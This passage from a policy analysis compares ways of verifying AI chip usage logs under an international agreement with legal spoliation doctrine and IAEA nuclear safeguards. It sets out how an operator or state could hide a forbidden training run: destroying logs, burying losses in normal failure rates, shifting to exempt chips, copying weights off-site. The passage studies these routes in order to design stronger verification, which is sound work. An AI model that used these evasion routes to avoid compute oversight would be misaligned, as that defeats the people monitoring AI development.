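Sanchirico's argument applies only partly to AI chips. Once the penalty for missing logs is high enough that destroying them is no longer worthwhile, raising it further does not discourage forbidden runs, because the operator keeps its logs and faces the penalty for the violation instead. But the parties to an AI agreement also need to know whether a forbidden model exists, so that they can respond to it. Sanchirico finds that as enforcement gets stricter, each further increase helps more in uncovering the truth, which is not the case for deterrence.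 The verifier therefore has a reason to set the penalty somewhat above the break-even level, in case it has underestimated the operator's incentive to destroy logs.

Tabbach argues in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that concealment isn't simply a waste, because its cost can act as a punishment, and may be a cheaper one for society than prison. Losing 32,000 chips would hurt an operator and delay its next run, but the operator would still have the model from the hidden run.

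Tabbach and Nussim warn in *Controlling Avoidance* that harsher penalties can lead to more crime because of the efforts offenders make to escape punishment. For example, a severe penalty might persuade an AI chip operator to set up a secret facility for faking chip failures, which would make a second forbidden run cheaper to hide than the first. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* adds that punishing one kind of concealment may not improve deterrence if offenders can switch to another that is harder to punish. An operator facing heavy penalties for missing logs might move its run to chips that are exempt from logging, so the verifier has to watch those chips too.

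### What honest operators would pay

Heavy penalties for missing logs also affect honest operators. Suppose the verifier imposes the full $3.17 billion penalty whenever a count test raises an alarm, and the test has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per operator per quarter. Among 100 honest operators, the verifier would wrongly impose the penalty about once every two and a half years.

A charge for each missing log would be fairer. Dividing $3.17 billion by 32,000 gives about $99,000 per log, nearly four times the price of the chip. If the charge applied from the first log, an honest operator that lost 200 logs a quarter would pay $79 million a year. If it applied only to logs above the alarm threshold (445 when failure rates vary by 30%), that operator would rarely pay, and usually for only a few logs when it did. An operator hiding the large run would still pay for nearly all of its missing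 logs.

The drawback is that an operator pays nothing for the first 445 missing logs. An operator with 200 benign losses could therefore hide another 245 logs without paying, and 245 H100s can perform about 7.6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. That is negligible under a limit of 10²⁶ operations but uncomfortably close to a limit of 10²⁴.

Accidents that destroy a whole hall need separate treatment. At $99,000 per log, an honest operator that lost 2,000 chips in a fire would owe more than $150 million. The verifier could waive the charge once inspectors confirmed the cause and counted the chips, but the operator could not be sure in advance that it would.

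*Reconsidering Spoliation Doctrine Through the Lens of Tort Law* describes litigants who don't know what conduct courts will punish and so keep far too much electronic data, at "staggering financial costs". A chip operator who is unsure what will be punished might likewise keep every shard from every snapshot. Clear rules about which records to keep, and for how long, would avoid much of this expense.

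### When the gain exceeds any fine

The calculation so far begins after the forbidden run. Before it, the operator compares the expected gain $G$ with the cheaper of its two options, keeping the logs or destroying them. The penalties deter the run only if

$$G < \min(q_1F,\; K+mM+q_0F).$$

With the penalty for missing logs set at $3.17 billion, both options cost $4.5 billion. An operator that expects to gain more than that would go ahead anyway.

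A company might expect to gain far more from a model that put it years ahead of its competitors. The verifier could raise the penalties, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so fines above that amount add no deterrence. The cost of destroying chips is also modest by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, ten times the value of the 32,000 H100s.

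Fines work even less well against states. No international court can easily force a powerful state to pay, and a state that fines a company it owns is only moving its own money. A state can also hide losses better than a company can. Shavit notes that a government might force several firms to contribute chips to one run. Suppose a country has 20 operators, each with 100,000 chips and each normally losing 800 logs a year. Hiding a year-long run of 10²⁶ operations would add 7,900 missing logs to the usual 16,000. If the country's loss rate had a year-to-year standard deviation of 30%, that would be less than two standard deviations above normal. The destroyed chips would be worth about $205 million, which many governments would consider cheap.

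Other penalties could reduce the gain from hiding a training run. The parties could agree to stop chip deliveries to a state with too many unexplained missing logs, or to allow the other parties to train a model of the same size. The second penalty would cancel much of the advantage of cheating, but it would also lead to more of the models that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The verifier can also act before the run finishes. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and checking chips continuously. Frequent checks make destruction much less useful. After one week, about half of the 32,000 chips would have logged at least one snapshot, so if the verifier read every log weekly, the operator would have to destroy about 16,000 chips while it still needed them for training.

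## How courts treat lost evidence

Before a verifier can penalise an operator for missing logs, it has to decide whether the operator is to blame and what the logs would probably have shown. Courts face the same two questions in cases of *spoliation*, where a party loses, alters or destroys evidence it had a duty to preserve.

In the classic case, *Armory v Delamirie* (King's Bench, 1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and asked a goldsmith, Delamirie, to value it. Delamirie's apprentice took out the stones and handed back the empty socket. The boy sued, and the Chief Justice told the jury that unless Delamirie produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him". According to the case report, the jury awarded the value of the best jewels. The presumption was still limited to stones that would fit the socket, because the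 jewellers who testified had priced only those.

Lawyers still cite *Armory v Delamirie* for the maxim that everything is presumed against a spoliator, a party who destroys or withholds evidence. Unlike Delamirie, who could presumably have produced the jewel if it was as poor as he claimed, an operator whose chip has burned cannot produce even a harmless log. Modern courts therefore ask more questions before they presume anything.

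### From duty to remedy

American courts consider whether the party had a duty to preserve the evidence, whether the evidence is really lost, what the party's state of mind was, how far the loss harmed the other side (*prejudice*), and what remedy fits. For electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure turns these elements into a sequence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (2026), sets out the rule in full:

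1. *Duty.* The party should have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or expected one.
2. *Reasonable steps.* The information is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If it took them and the information disappeared anyway, the rule provides no remedy.
3. *Replacement.* Nobody can restore the information or replace it through further discovery, the process by which the parties obtain evidence from each other and from third parties.
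4. *Prejudice.* If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm.
5. *Intent.* Only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment by default.

Prejudice, or harm to a party's case, is hard to prove when that party has never seen the lost evidence. Laster (2026), in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation*, describes the approach of Delaware's Court of Chancery, a state court for business disputes. The injured party only has to explain plausibly how the evidence could have mattered. The party that lost it must then convince the court that the loss did no harm.

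Courts disagree about how strong the evidence of intent must be. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning intent is more likely than not (*Hoffer v. Tellone*, 2025). It reasoned that intent is hard to prove and usually rests on circumstantial evidence, so a stricter standard would weaken deterrence. The Delaware district court instead found "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, before presuming anything about deleted texts.

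Rule 37(e) covers electronic information but not physical objects, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. If an operator carelessly shreds a board carrying an AI chip, the log on it is electronic information, and a federal court would need proof of intent before presuming anything about its contents. The board itself is a physical object that might have shown signs of tampering. In the Second Circuit, careless destruction of the board could still support an adverse inference, because *Hoffer* left the older rule in place for non-electronic evidence.

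### Why carelessness stopped being enough

The older rule comes from *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge*, a 2002 Second Circuit decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone* recounts that the decision allowed a jury to infer that negligently lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". Otherwise the loss would harm the party that needed the evidence and did nothing wrong. Several other appeals courts also accepted negligence as enough for this inference, but some did not.

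The committee that rewrote Rule 37(e) in 2015 rejected this standard for electronic information. It argued in its notes that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably do so because it would hurt them, but that even gross negligence does not support that conclusion, since information lost by accident could have helped either side.

A careless loss has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it is about as likely whether or not the log showed a violation. Suppose one log in 100 shows a violation, and a careless operator loses logs regardless of their contents. About one in 100 of the lost logs would then have shown a violation, so a verifier that assumed they all did would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

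Carelessness may not be entirely neutral, since an operator with something to hide has less reason to look after its records. But even if incriminating logs were twice as likely as other logs to go missing, they would make up only about 2% of the lost logs. The more serious objection is that an operator can choose to be careless. It can skip backups for years in the hope that an accident will destroy incriminating logs, without ever planning to destroy any particular log.

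The version of Rule 37(e) used in Delaware's state courts allows a presumption against a party that acted recklessly, meaning it knew its conduct might destroy evidence and went ahead. An operator that switched off log backups after a warning would probably count as reckless, but one that never noticed a broken backup might not.

Requiring intent also makes the court's response change abruptly when the probability of concealment crosses a threshold. In the earlier example of a ruined rack, the evidence raised that probability from 1% to 23%. A court applying the preponderance standard would find no intent and presume nothing, although one such operator in four or five would be hiding a training run. With a whistleblower's report, the probability was 77%, and the court could presume that all the lost logs were unfavourable.

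The 2015 rule lets courts remedy the harm from lost evidence even when they don't find that the loss was meant to deprive the other side of it. In *Hernandez v. DiBiaso*, a sexual harassment case decided in Illinois in March 2026, the plaintiff had sold her phone without saving its contents, although her lawyer had told her to keep everything. The judge found no such intent because she gave "credible" reasons for the sale, according to EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026). But the screenshots she had chosen to keep were not an adequate substitute. The judge recommended letting the jury hear about the sale and what the phone probably held, without instructing jurors to presume or infer anything from the loss, according to eDiscovery Today's *Sale of Cellphone Leads to No Intent to Deprive for Plaintiff* (2026).

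*Amended Rule 37(e)*, a later *Judicature* article, counted over 60 decisions in which judges ignored the new rule, often without explanation.

### How judges infer intent

People rarely admit that they destroyed evidence to win a case, so judges infer intent from the circumstances. According to Sidley's *A Decision from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed the timing of the destruction, affirmative steps to delete evidence and selective preservation as signs of intent in *Jones v. Riot Hospitality* (2024). It did not matter that the forensic specialist could not count the deliberate deletions or confirm that every deletion was deliberate.

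Timing and selectivity were both central to the World Wrestling Entertainment case. Shareholders alleged that Vince McMahon, who controlled the company, had steered its sale to a friend in return for a senior role and help with a federal investigation. In June 2022 the company ordered him and other executives to preserve their messages. On 5 August the Justice Department asked the company for information about McMahon. The same day, the company's president, Nick Khan, set his chat with McMahon on the messaging app Signal to delete messages after an hour. McMahon's daughter Stephanie did the same on 10 August, the day they both had lunch with the prospective buyer. Khan changed settings again on 3 January 2023, when the board refused to take McMahon back.

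The executives said they were unfamiliar with Signal's settings, but Laster did not believe them because they had changed them so often. They also argued that a few lost messages could not matter when the companies involved had produced more than 37,000 documents. Laster replied that nobody knew how many messages were missing, and that people who delete selectively probably delete the most revealing ones. An operator with 99,740 readable logs and 260 missing ones might make the same argument, and it would fail for the same reason if the operator had chosen which logs to lose. Laster found the executives at least reckless, which was enough under Delaware's rule, and did not decide whether they had acted intentionally.

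A court may infer intent from a suspicious gap in the evidence even if no one knows how the gap arose. In *Peddada v. Catholic Health Initiatives*, decided in Colorado in January 2026, the record contained texts about stress at work from before and after the plaintiff's dismissal but none from around that time. The judge inferred intent but declined to dismiss the case, according to ACEDS's *Get in the Preservation Game*. In another Delaware case that year, the deletions came in two waves, one around the time of the requests for evidence and the other around a motion to enforce them, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026).

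Courts also treat a party's explanation for a loss as evidence. The lawyer Michael Berman recounts the case of Pable, a former Chicago Transit Authority employee who said his Signal messages had vanished when a colleague deleted them. After a Signal executive swore that the app did not work that way, Pable said he had specially configured his phone to allow it, which he had not mentioned when questioned earlier. The trial court did not believe him and dismissed his case, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2025.

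Claims that evidence was lost by accident can be hard to believe. Khoury (2025), in *From a lawnmower to the North Sea*, describes an Australian employee accused of soliciting his former employer's clients. He blamed water for the loss of one phone and a lawnmower for the loss of a second. After an examination of a third phone, the court inferred that someone had reset its call logs and deleted messages from the crucial period. In a 2022 English libel trial, Rebekah Vardy said that she had lost her WhatsApp messages while transferring them to her lawyer, and her agent said that her own phone had fallen into the North Sea. The judge found that both losses were probably deliberate. Each accident was possible, but the innocent explanation required two independent accidents to destroy both ends of the same conversation. That reasoning is weaker for AI chips, because one power surge can destroy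 hundreds of them.

Judges sometimes refuse to infer intent when evidence is missing. In *Hoffer*, a man claimed that police had used excessive force when they tasered him. The taser logged its use and recorded a video each time it fired. An officer testified that he had fired it twice during the arrest and that the first video "had somehow been overwritten", but the log showed only one use. The trial judge was not convinced that the first video had ever existed, and thought that officers hiding the first firing would not have testified to it. He refused to give an adverse inference instruction, and the appeals court upheld his decision.

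The Delaware district court made a similar distinction within a single case. A businessman, Jason Gerstman, admitted deleting texts to a former employee, and the court presumed those texts were unfavourable. His call records also omitted three calls from December 2023 that appeared in the other caller's records. He denied deleting them, and the court refused to find spoliation because the other side had shown a mismatch between the records, but not that he had suppressed anything. The court left the other side free to try again with better evidence.

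### Inference, presumption and burden of proof

Once a court decides to hold a loss against a party, it has several ways of doing so.

| Measure | Effect | If nobody offers more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | The fact-finder may conclude that the lost evidence was unfavourable | Either side may win |
| Presumption | The fact-finder must accept a fact until the other side rebuts it | The party that lost the evidence loses on that fact |
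| Shifted burden of proof | The party that lost the evidence must persuade the court | That party loses on the issue |

Under the general American federal rule on presumptions, a presumption is easier to overcome than a shifted burden. The party facing the presumption has to produce some evidence against the presumed fact, but the other side still has to persuade the court. If the burden shifts, the party it shifts to has to persuade the court.

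Laster combined the two by presuming five facts, including that the buyer's promise of a continued role had influenced McMahon, and requiring the defendants to disprove them by clear and convincing evidence. He could have gone further, as the court did in an earlier Delaware case when it ruled that a spoliator could not win any important factual dispute on his own word alone. The wrestling case settled just before trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Head Off UFC Merger Suit* (2026), so the defendants never tried to rebut the presumed facts.

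Raising the standard of proof can matter more than shifting the burden. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that an operator lost its logs honestly. The operator wins if the verifier has to prove concealment. It also wins if the operator has to prove that honest loss is more likely than not (the preponderance standard). It loses only if it has to prove honest loss by clear and convincing evidence, a standard that has no official percentage but that lawyers often put at about 75%.

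An adverse inference is flexible because the fact-finder can give a suspicious loss as much or as little weight as it deserves. The objection is that a jury has little basis for choosing the weight. It may punish the party for misconduct while believing it is weighing evidence, or count the same suspicion twice, first to find that the loss was intentional and then to find that the lost evidence was damaging.

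Dale Nance, an American scholar of evidence law, has developed this objection since his 1991 article *Missing Evidence*. He separates how strongly the available evidence favours one side from how complete that evidence is. He thinks judges should deal with incompleteness, mainly by giving parties reasons to preserve and produce evidence, and should generally impose sanctions themselves instead of inviting juries to guess at what is missing. Under this approach, an AI chip operator with an incomplete record could face extra inspections even if nobody thought it was hiding anything. The drawback is that a sanction set without regard to whether the loss looks deliberate may be far too harsh for an accident or too mild for concealment.

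A presumption is more predictable than an inference, so it gives the operator a clearer reason to keep its logs. It also puts the burden of uncertainty on the party that could have prevented it and usually knows most about it. But innocent parties lose evidence too, and some cannot prove how. Most GPU incidents at the German computing centre discussed earlier had incomplete telemetry, so an honest operator would often fail a test that required complete records. A presumption is therefore fair only if honest operators can normally rebut it with records they are likely to have.

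### When a state controls the evidence

A state may refuse to let foreign verifiers search its buildings or question its staff. The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove directly who had laid the mines or that Albania knew about them.

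The court held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved that it knew about the mines nor shifted the burden of proof. But that control kept Britain from obtaining direct proof, so the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that Albanian lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines. The court found Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

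In *Corfu Channel*, the court let Britain prove its case by inference but did not lower the standard of proof. The inferences still had to leave "no room" for reasonable doubt, which is a stricter standard than either of the American ones. The court also drew no adverse conclusion from Britain's refusal to produce naval orders, which it withheld on grounds of secrecy. For AI chips, the decision supports relying on power readings and network patterns when a state controls the data centre, but it gives much less support to a finding based on missing logs alone.

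Later tribunals have differed on whether to shift the burden of proof. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice declined to shift it, although Serbia had produced defence council documents with passages blacked out. In 2022, when the court assessed what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for a war, it did shift the burden for one district that Uganda had occupied. Uganda had to show that particular injuries there did not result from its failures as the occupying power.

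The European Court of Human Rights goes further when someone dies in custody. The authorities must provide a satisfactory and convincing explanation, because they alone know most of what happened. In commercial arbitration, the International Bar Association's widely used rules of evidence let a tribunal draw an adverse inference when a party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce a document the tribunal ordered. A chip failure might well count as a satisfactory explanation under either approach.

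### Applying the elements to a dead chip

A law that requires usage logs would settle the first element. In the wrestling case, the sides disagreed by months about when the executives should have started saving messages about the sale, but a chip operator would have to keep logs from the day it switched the chip on. The law would also remove the doubt that defeated the claim in *Hoffer*, because any chip that had worked at all should have had a log.

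Whether a log counts as lost depends on what can replace it. If one chip from the 4,030-chip run in Shavit's example dies, the logs of the other 4,029 still contain evidence of the run, so the verifier has lost little. If all 4,030 logs disappear, none remain to replace the others. The verifier also should not accept a selection of files that the operator chose to keep, for the same reason that the judge in *Hernandez* did not accept the plaintiff's screenshots.

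Most disputes would then be about whether the operator took reasonable steps to preserve its logs. An operator that kept copies off-site, tried to read each failing chip before removing it, and kept dead boards for laboratory examination would have a good defence even if it still lost some logs. If the court accepted that defence, the operator would face no sanctions under Rule 37(e) for the loss. Judges may make allowances for people with little experience of lawsuits, but a company running 100,000 AI chips could hardly expect the same.

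Suppose an operator normally stores failed boards for ten days, but a recycler collects 40 of them early because a clerk misread a date. The operator was negligent. Under a rule like 37(e), the verifier could demand power records or extra inspections to make up for the loss, but could not presume that the logs showed a forbidden run. If the operator had instead shredded the 40 boards the day after the verifier asked for them, and all 40 came from one network group, the timing and selectivity would point to intent. The evidence of intent would be stronger if the operator first blamed the recycler, then blamed a flood after the recycler produced its collection records.

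Courts can make such findings because they have powers that a verifier may lack. The judges in the Pable and wrestling cases had sworn testimony and forensic examinations of phones. A foreign inspectorate that cannot question technicians or search their messages could rarely prove intent. An agreement that requires proof of intent should therefore give the verifier access to staff and internal records. If states refuse that access, a recklessness standard would be easier to apply, because the verifier could compare the operator's conduct with the written warnings and instructions it had received.

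## How nuclear inspectors treat breaks in their monitoring

When a seal breaks or a camera stops, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes around the world, first ask whether they can still vouch for the material it was monitoring. If they can't, they measure the material again. They start with the material rather than with intent because they often work in countries where they can't put technicians under oath or search their phones.

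### Accounts, seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks, called safeguards, aim to detect the diversion of nuclear material early enough for other states to respond. Most safeguards follow the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). It makes accounting for the material the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures".

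Accounting works much as it does in a warehouse. The operator divides its plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and regularly takes stock. The state reports the figures, and inspectors check them against the records and their own measurements.

Containment means walls, containers and equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving nuclear material unnoticed. Seals show whether anyone has breached it. Some are simple metal or fibre-optic loops with a unique number and markings. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that keeps a cryptographically protected log of every opening and closing, much like a usage log on an AI chip. Inspectors carry out surveillance with cameras and other recording devices, or by watching in person.

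Together these measures preserve *continuity of knowledge*. An inspector who measured a container last year and finds its seal intact can rely on that measurement. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) uses the phrase to explain containment and surveillance, and defines the other terms that matter for a missing record.

| Term | Meaning in nuclear safeguards | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
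| Continuity of knowledge | An unbroken basis for relying on an earlier verification | An unbroken series of signed messages from a chip |
| Discrepancy | An inconsistency within the operator's records, or between them and the state's reports or inspectors' observations | A chip that the operator lists as dead but that draws power |
| Anomaly | An "unusual observable condition which might result from diversion", or a problem that restricts the Agency's ability to reach a conclusion | Missing logs concentrated in one network group |
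| Accidental loss | "Irretrievable and inadvertent loss of nuclear material as the result of an operational accident" | Chips burned in a fire |
| Material unaccounted for | The stock according to the books minus the stock that the operator finds | Chips in the registry minus chips that inspectors find |

Anomalies include refusing inspectors access and failing to meet a safeguards objective "regardless of the reason", so an anomaly need not suggest that anything was stolen. The Agency treats a discrepancy as resolved once it finds an innocent cause or another satisfactory explanation. If nobody can explain it, inspectors may conclude that material is missing.

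When a nuclear operator records an accidental loss, the amount of material that should be in stock falls, so a false entry could hide a theft. The IAEA warns that if nobody verifies such entries, which include discards and transfers to waste, operators can use them to adjust the balance to any figure they want. An AI chip operator could similarly hide missing chips with a false list of scrapped boards.

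### Why large plants never balance exactly

To close the books on an area, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E.$$

$P_B$ is the stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ everything added, $Y$ everything removed, and $P_E$ the stock at the end. Suppose a plant begins with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and finds 517 kg at the end. According to its books, it should have 520 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

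If the material consists of separate items that stay intact, such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem. But a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases should expect some imbalance. Every scale and chemical analysis has some error, and material that settles in pipes, filters and machinery, which inspectors call *hold-up*, is hard to measure. The MUF can also be negative, meaning that the plant seems to have gained material.

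The Agency therefore compares the MUF with its standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$, which combines the measurement errors of all four terms. It still uses standards from the 1970s, which put the expected error at 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

Even 1% is a lot of plutonium in a large plant. The Agency defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the 1% applies to that amount. The standard deviation is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is about 186 kg. A thief who took 8 kg over the year would have a 1.3% chance of setting off the alarm,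 compared with 1% if nothing were taken. For a 90% chance of detection, about 289 kg would have to go missing.

Balancing the material accounts every month would make a sudden theft easier to detect. Each balance would cover about 667 kg and have a standard deviation of 6.7 kg, so the chance of detecting 8 kg taken in one month would rise to about 13%. To detect a slow theft, the Agency also adds up the MUF over several periods, as in the sequential tests for missing logs. But some errors don't average out. A badly calibrated scale repeats the same error every month, just as a hot building raises an operator's chip failures every quarter.

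The Agency calls hiding a theft within this uncertainty "diversion into MUF". The thief doesn't need to falsify the accounts, because measurement error could explain the shortfall they show. An AI chip operator could similarly hide a few deliberate losses among its ordinary failures. Seals and cameras are valuable in a large plant partly because the accounts alone cannot detect a theft of this size.

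### Plutonium stuck in the machinery at Tokai

About 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, built up inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, in roughly five years of operation. This became public in 1994. Plutonium powder had stuck to the inside of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which the plant processed it. The operator had instruments that could estimate the amount from outside the boxes, and the Agency did not accuse Japan of diversion.

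The innocent explanation was plausible, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm it. An instrument error of 10%, for example, would leave the amount of plutonium uncertain by 7 kg. The operator eventually cleaned out the equipment and replaced old glove boxes, at a reported cost of about $100 million. By late 1996 it had reduced the amount in question to less than 10 kg. Most of the plutonium was therefore still in the plant, though the remainder could have been as much as a significant quantity.

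In January 2003, Japanese officials acknowledged that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than calculations had predicted, a shortfall of about 3%. In April they reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, mainly by revising their estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much had decayed. Part of the original shortfall arose because the prediction was too high. Overestimating how many chip usage logs should survive would similarly make logs that never existed appear to be missing.

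Both cases took years to resolve, and neither required anyone to prove intent. The fuel plant's operator had to find the plutonium, even if it had a good excuse for not having measured it.

### When a camera fails or a seal breaks

Suppose a store holds 400 canisters, each with 2 kg of plutonium, behind a door with a camera and an electronic seal. The camera fails for nine days.

The inspectors may notice the fault themselves, because modern equipment regularly transmits data on its condition. Otherwise, the Agency expects to be told "by the fastest means available" if a device has been compromised, including when staff break a seal by accident or in an emergency. Paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153 also requires the state to file a *special report* if it believes that it may have lost more material than an agreed limit, or if the containment has unexpectedly changed in a way that could have let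 someone remove material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.36 Special reports* requires American operators under these safeguards to report such events immediately by telephone.

Next, the inspectors review the devices that kept working. They examine the seal, how it was attached, and the container or door it secured, because someone could cut through the wall and leave the seal intact. They can also read the seal's log of openings and check any radiation detectors at the exit. If these show that nobody entered, the inspectors still have continuity of knowledge and don't need to open any canisters. Where material is difficult to remeasure, the Agency normally uses two kinds of containment or surveillance so that it doesn't have to remeasure when one fails.

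If the seal failed too, inspectors have to measure the material. The IAEA points out that an alarm from a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has removed anything, and that measuring the material is what ultimately resolves it. They can measure a random sample, whose size comes from

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of canisters, $\beta$ the acceptable probability of missing a theft, and $D$ the number of canisters that a thief would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Here $D$ is 8/2 = 4. A 90% chance of detecting the theft requires 176 of the 400 canisters, and a 50% chance requires 64. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an empty canister when they measure it.

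Inspectors can "freeze" the store by sealing it again so that nothing changes while they work. If the sample or the records leave doubts, inspectors can take an interim inventory to re-establish how much material is there. They then apply new seals, and the new measurement becomes the basis for later checks.

This procedure works because plutonium taken during the nine days would still be missing afterwards. A thief could temporarily hide the loss by borrowing material from another plant, so the Agency sometimes inspects several plants at once. Inspectors also have to watch for dummy items, such as fake fuel assemblies, just as chip inspectors have to watch for replica servers.

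### When the Agency cannot verify

If inspectors cannot get to the material, or the state's explanations don't satisfy them, the Agency can seek a special inspection, which may cover places and information outside its routine access. Under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153, the Agency's Board of Governors can also call on the state to take a step that is "essential and urgent" for verification. The state must then act without delay, even if it is formally disputing the matter.

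Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it may report the state to the UN Security Council and take other measures under the Agency's founding statute, such as suspending assistance to the state. The Board does not have to find that the state diverted anything. The VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that the drafters expected diversion to be hard to prove, so they allowed a finding of non-compliance when the Agency can't rule diversion out.

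The definition of diversion helps the Agency in a similar way. It covers removing material from peaceful use to make weapons or "for purposes unknown", so an inspector who establishes that plutonium has left a plant without explanation doesn't have to show that it was taken to make weapons.

These rules put much of the risk of uncertainty on the state, but they give an honest state some protection. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer more. The Board is also free to do nothing, because the rules say only that it "may" act. However, a state can take most disputes under the agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19.

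A court that applies a presumption draws a conclusion about what the lost evidence contained, whereas the Board can act on its inability to verify without assuming anything about where the material went.

### Iran's lost continuity

The Agency has had to apply this distinction repeatedly in Iran. Iran's agreement with the IAEA obliges the government to keep an accounting system for all its nuclear material under safeguards. From January 2016 Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but it stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. It also stopped sharing recordings from equipment the Agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept running, but Iran would release the recordings only if the deal was revived. The Agency continued its ordinary inspections of Iran's declared uranium.

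In June 2021 someone sabotaged a workshop at Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The attack destroyed one of the International Atomic Energy Agency's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Inspectors later found that the destroyed camera's storage medium was missing. An AI chip's usage log could also disappear after a real attack that explains the broken device but not the missing memory.

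In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment connected with the deal. The Agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and inventory of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore it. It did not conclude from the missing recordings that Iran had built centrifuges for a secret plant. Inspectors could still weigh Iran's declared enriched uranium, but they could not determine afterwards how many centrifuge parts its workshops had made without monitoring.

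On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, using the language of paragraph 19. The finding rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain traces of uranium at places it had never declared. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the Agency's inspectors left the country in early July.

The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. It would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, which is more than ten significant quantities. In its November 2025 report, the Agency said that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the declared material at the bombed sites and that verifying it was long overdue. Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites by then. The report did not allege that Iran had diverted the uranium.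 Some of it could have been buried, moved for safety or moved for another purpose, and the Agency could determine which only by inspection.

An enemy attack is about as good an excuse as a state could have for a break in monitoring. In Iran, it explained why the seals and cameras no longer worked, but Iran still had to account for its nuclear material, and the IAEA was no surer where that material was. If a drone hits a data centre, the verifier can likewise accept that the operator did not cause the loss, but should still insist on finding the chips.

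Iran's case also shows the weakness of this approach. The Board made its finding three years after the cameras were removed, and the finding mainly concerned other issues. A state that can tolerate diplomatic criticism may block monitoring for a long time without the Agency ever accusing it of diversion.

### Why past computation cannot be weighed

The nuclear comparison works well for the chips themselves. Chips, like fuel assemblies, are discrete items, so the accounts should balance exactly. If a registry lists 100,000 chips in a building and a complete count finds 99,990, measurement error can't explain the other ten, so either the registry is wrong or the chips are somewhere else.

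Checking chips after a monitoring gap, as nuclear inspectors check material, doesn't reveal what work the chips did during it. Suppose 2,000 chips send no logs for 30 days. Afterwards an inspector can count them, check their identities and confirm that their logging works again. In a plutonium store, the equivalent checks would largely close the gap. For chips, they show only that the operator still has them. A chip that trained a forbidden model for a month would pass the same checks as one that sat idle, and its working memory may have been overwritten thousands of times since.

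Plutonium is also conserved, apart from slow decay, so putting a kilogram in a bomb leaves the store a kilogram short. Inspectors can't use an equation like the one for MUF to show that a model is missing, because the operator can copy its weights to a disk, take the disk away and delete the original, and every chip will still be in its rack.

Nuclear activities also often leave physical traces. The IAEA wipes surfaces with clean cloth and analyses single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which can reveal what a plant processed in the past. Computation also leaves traces, such as power readings, network records and stored files, but most of these exist only if someone kept them. Inspectors cannot go back and measure the current into a chip if nobody recorded it at the time.

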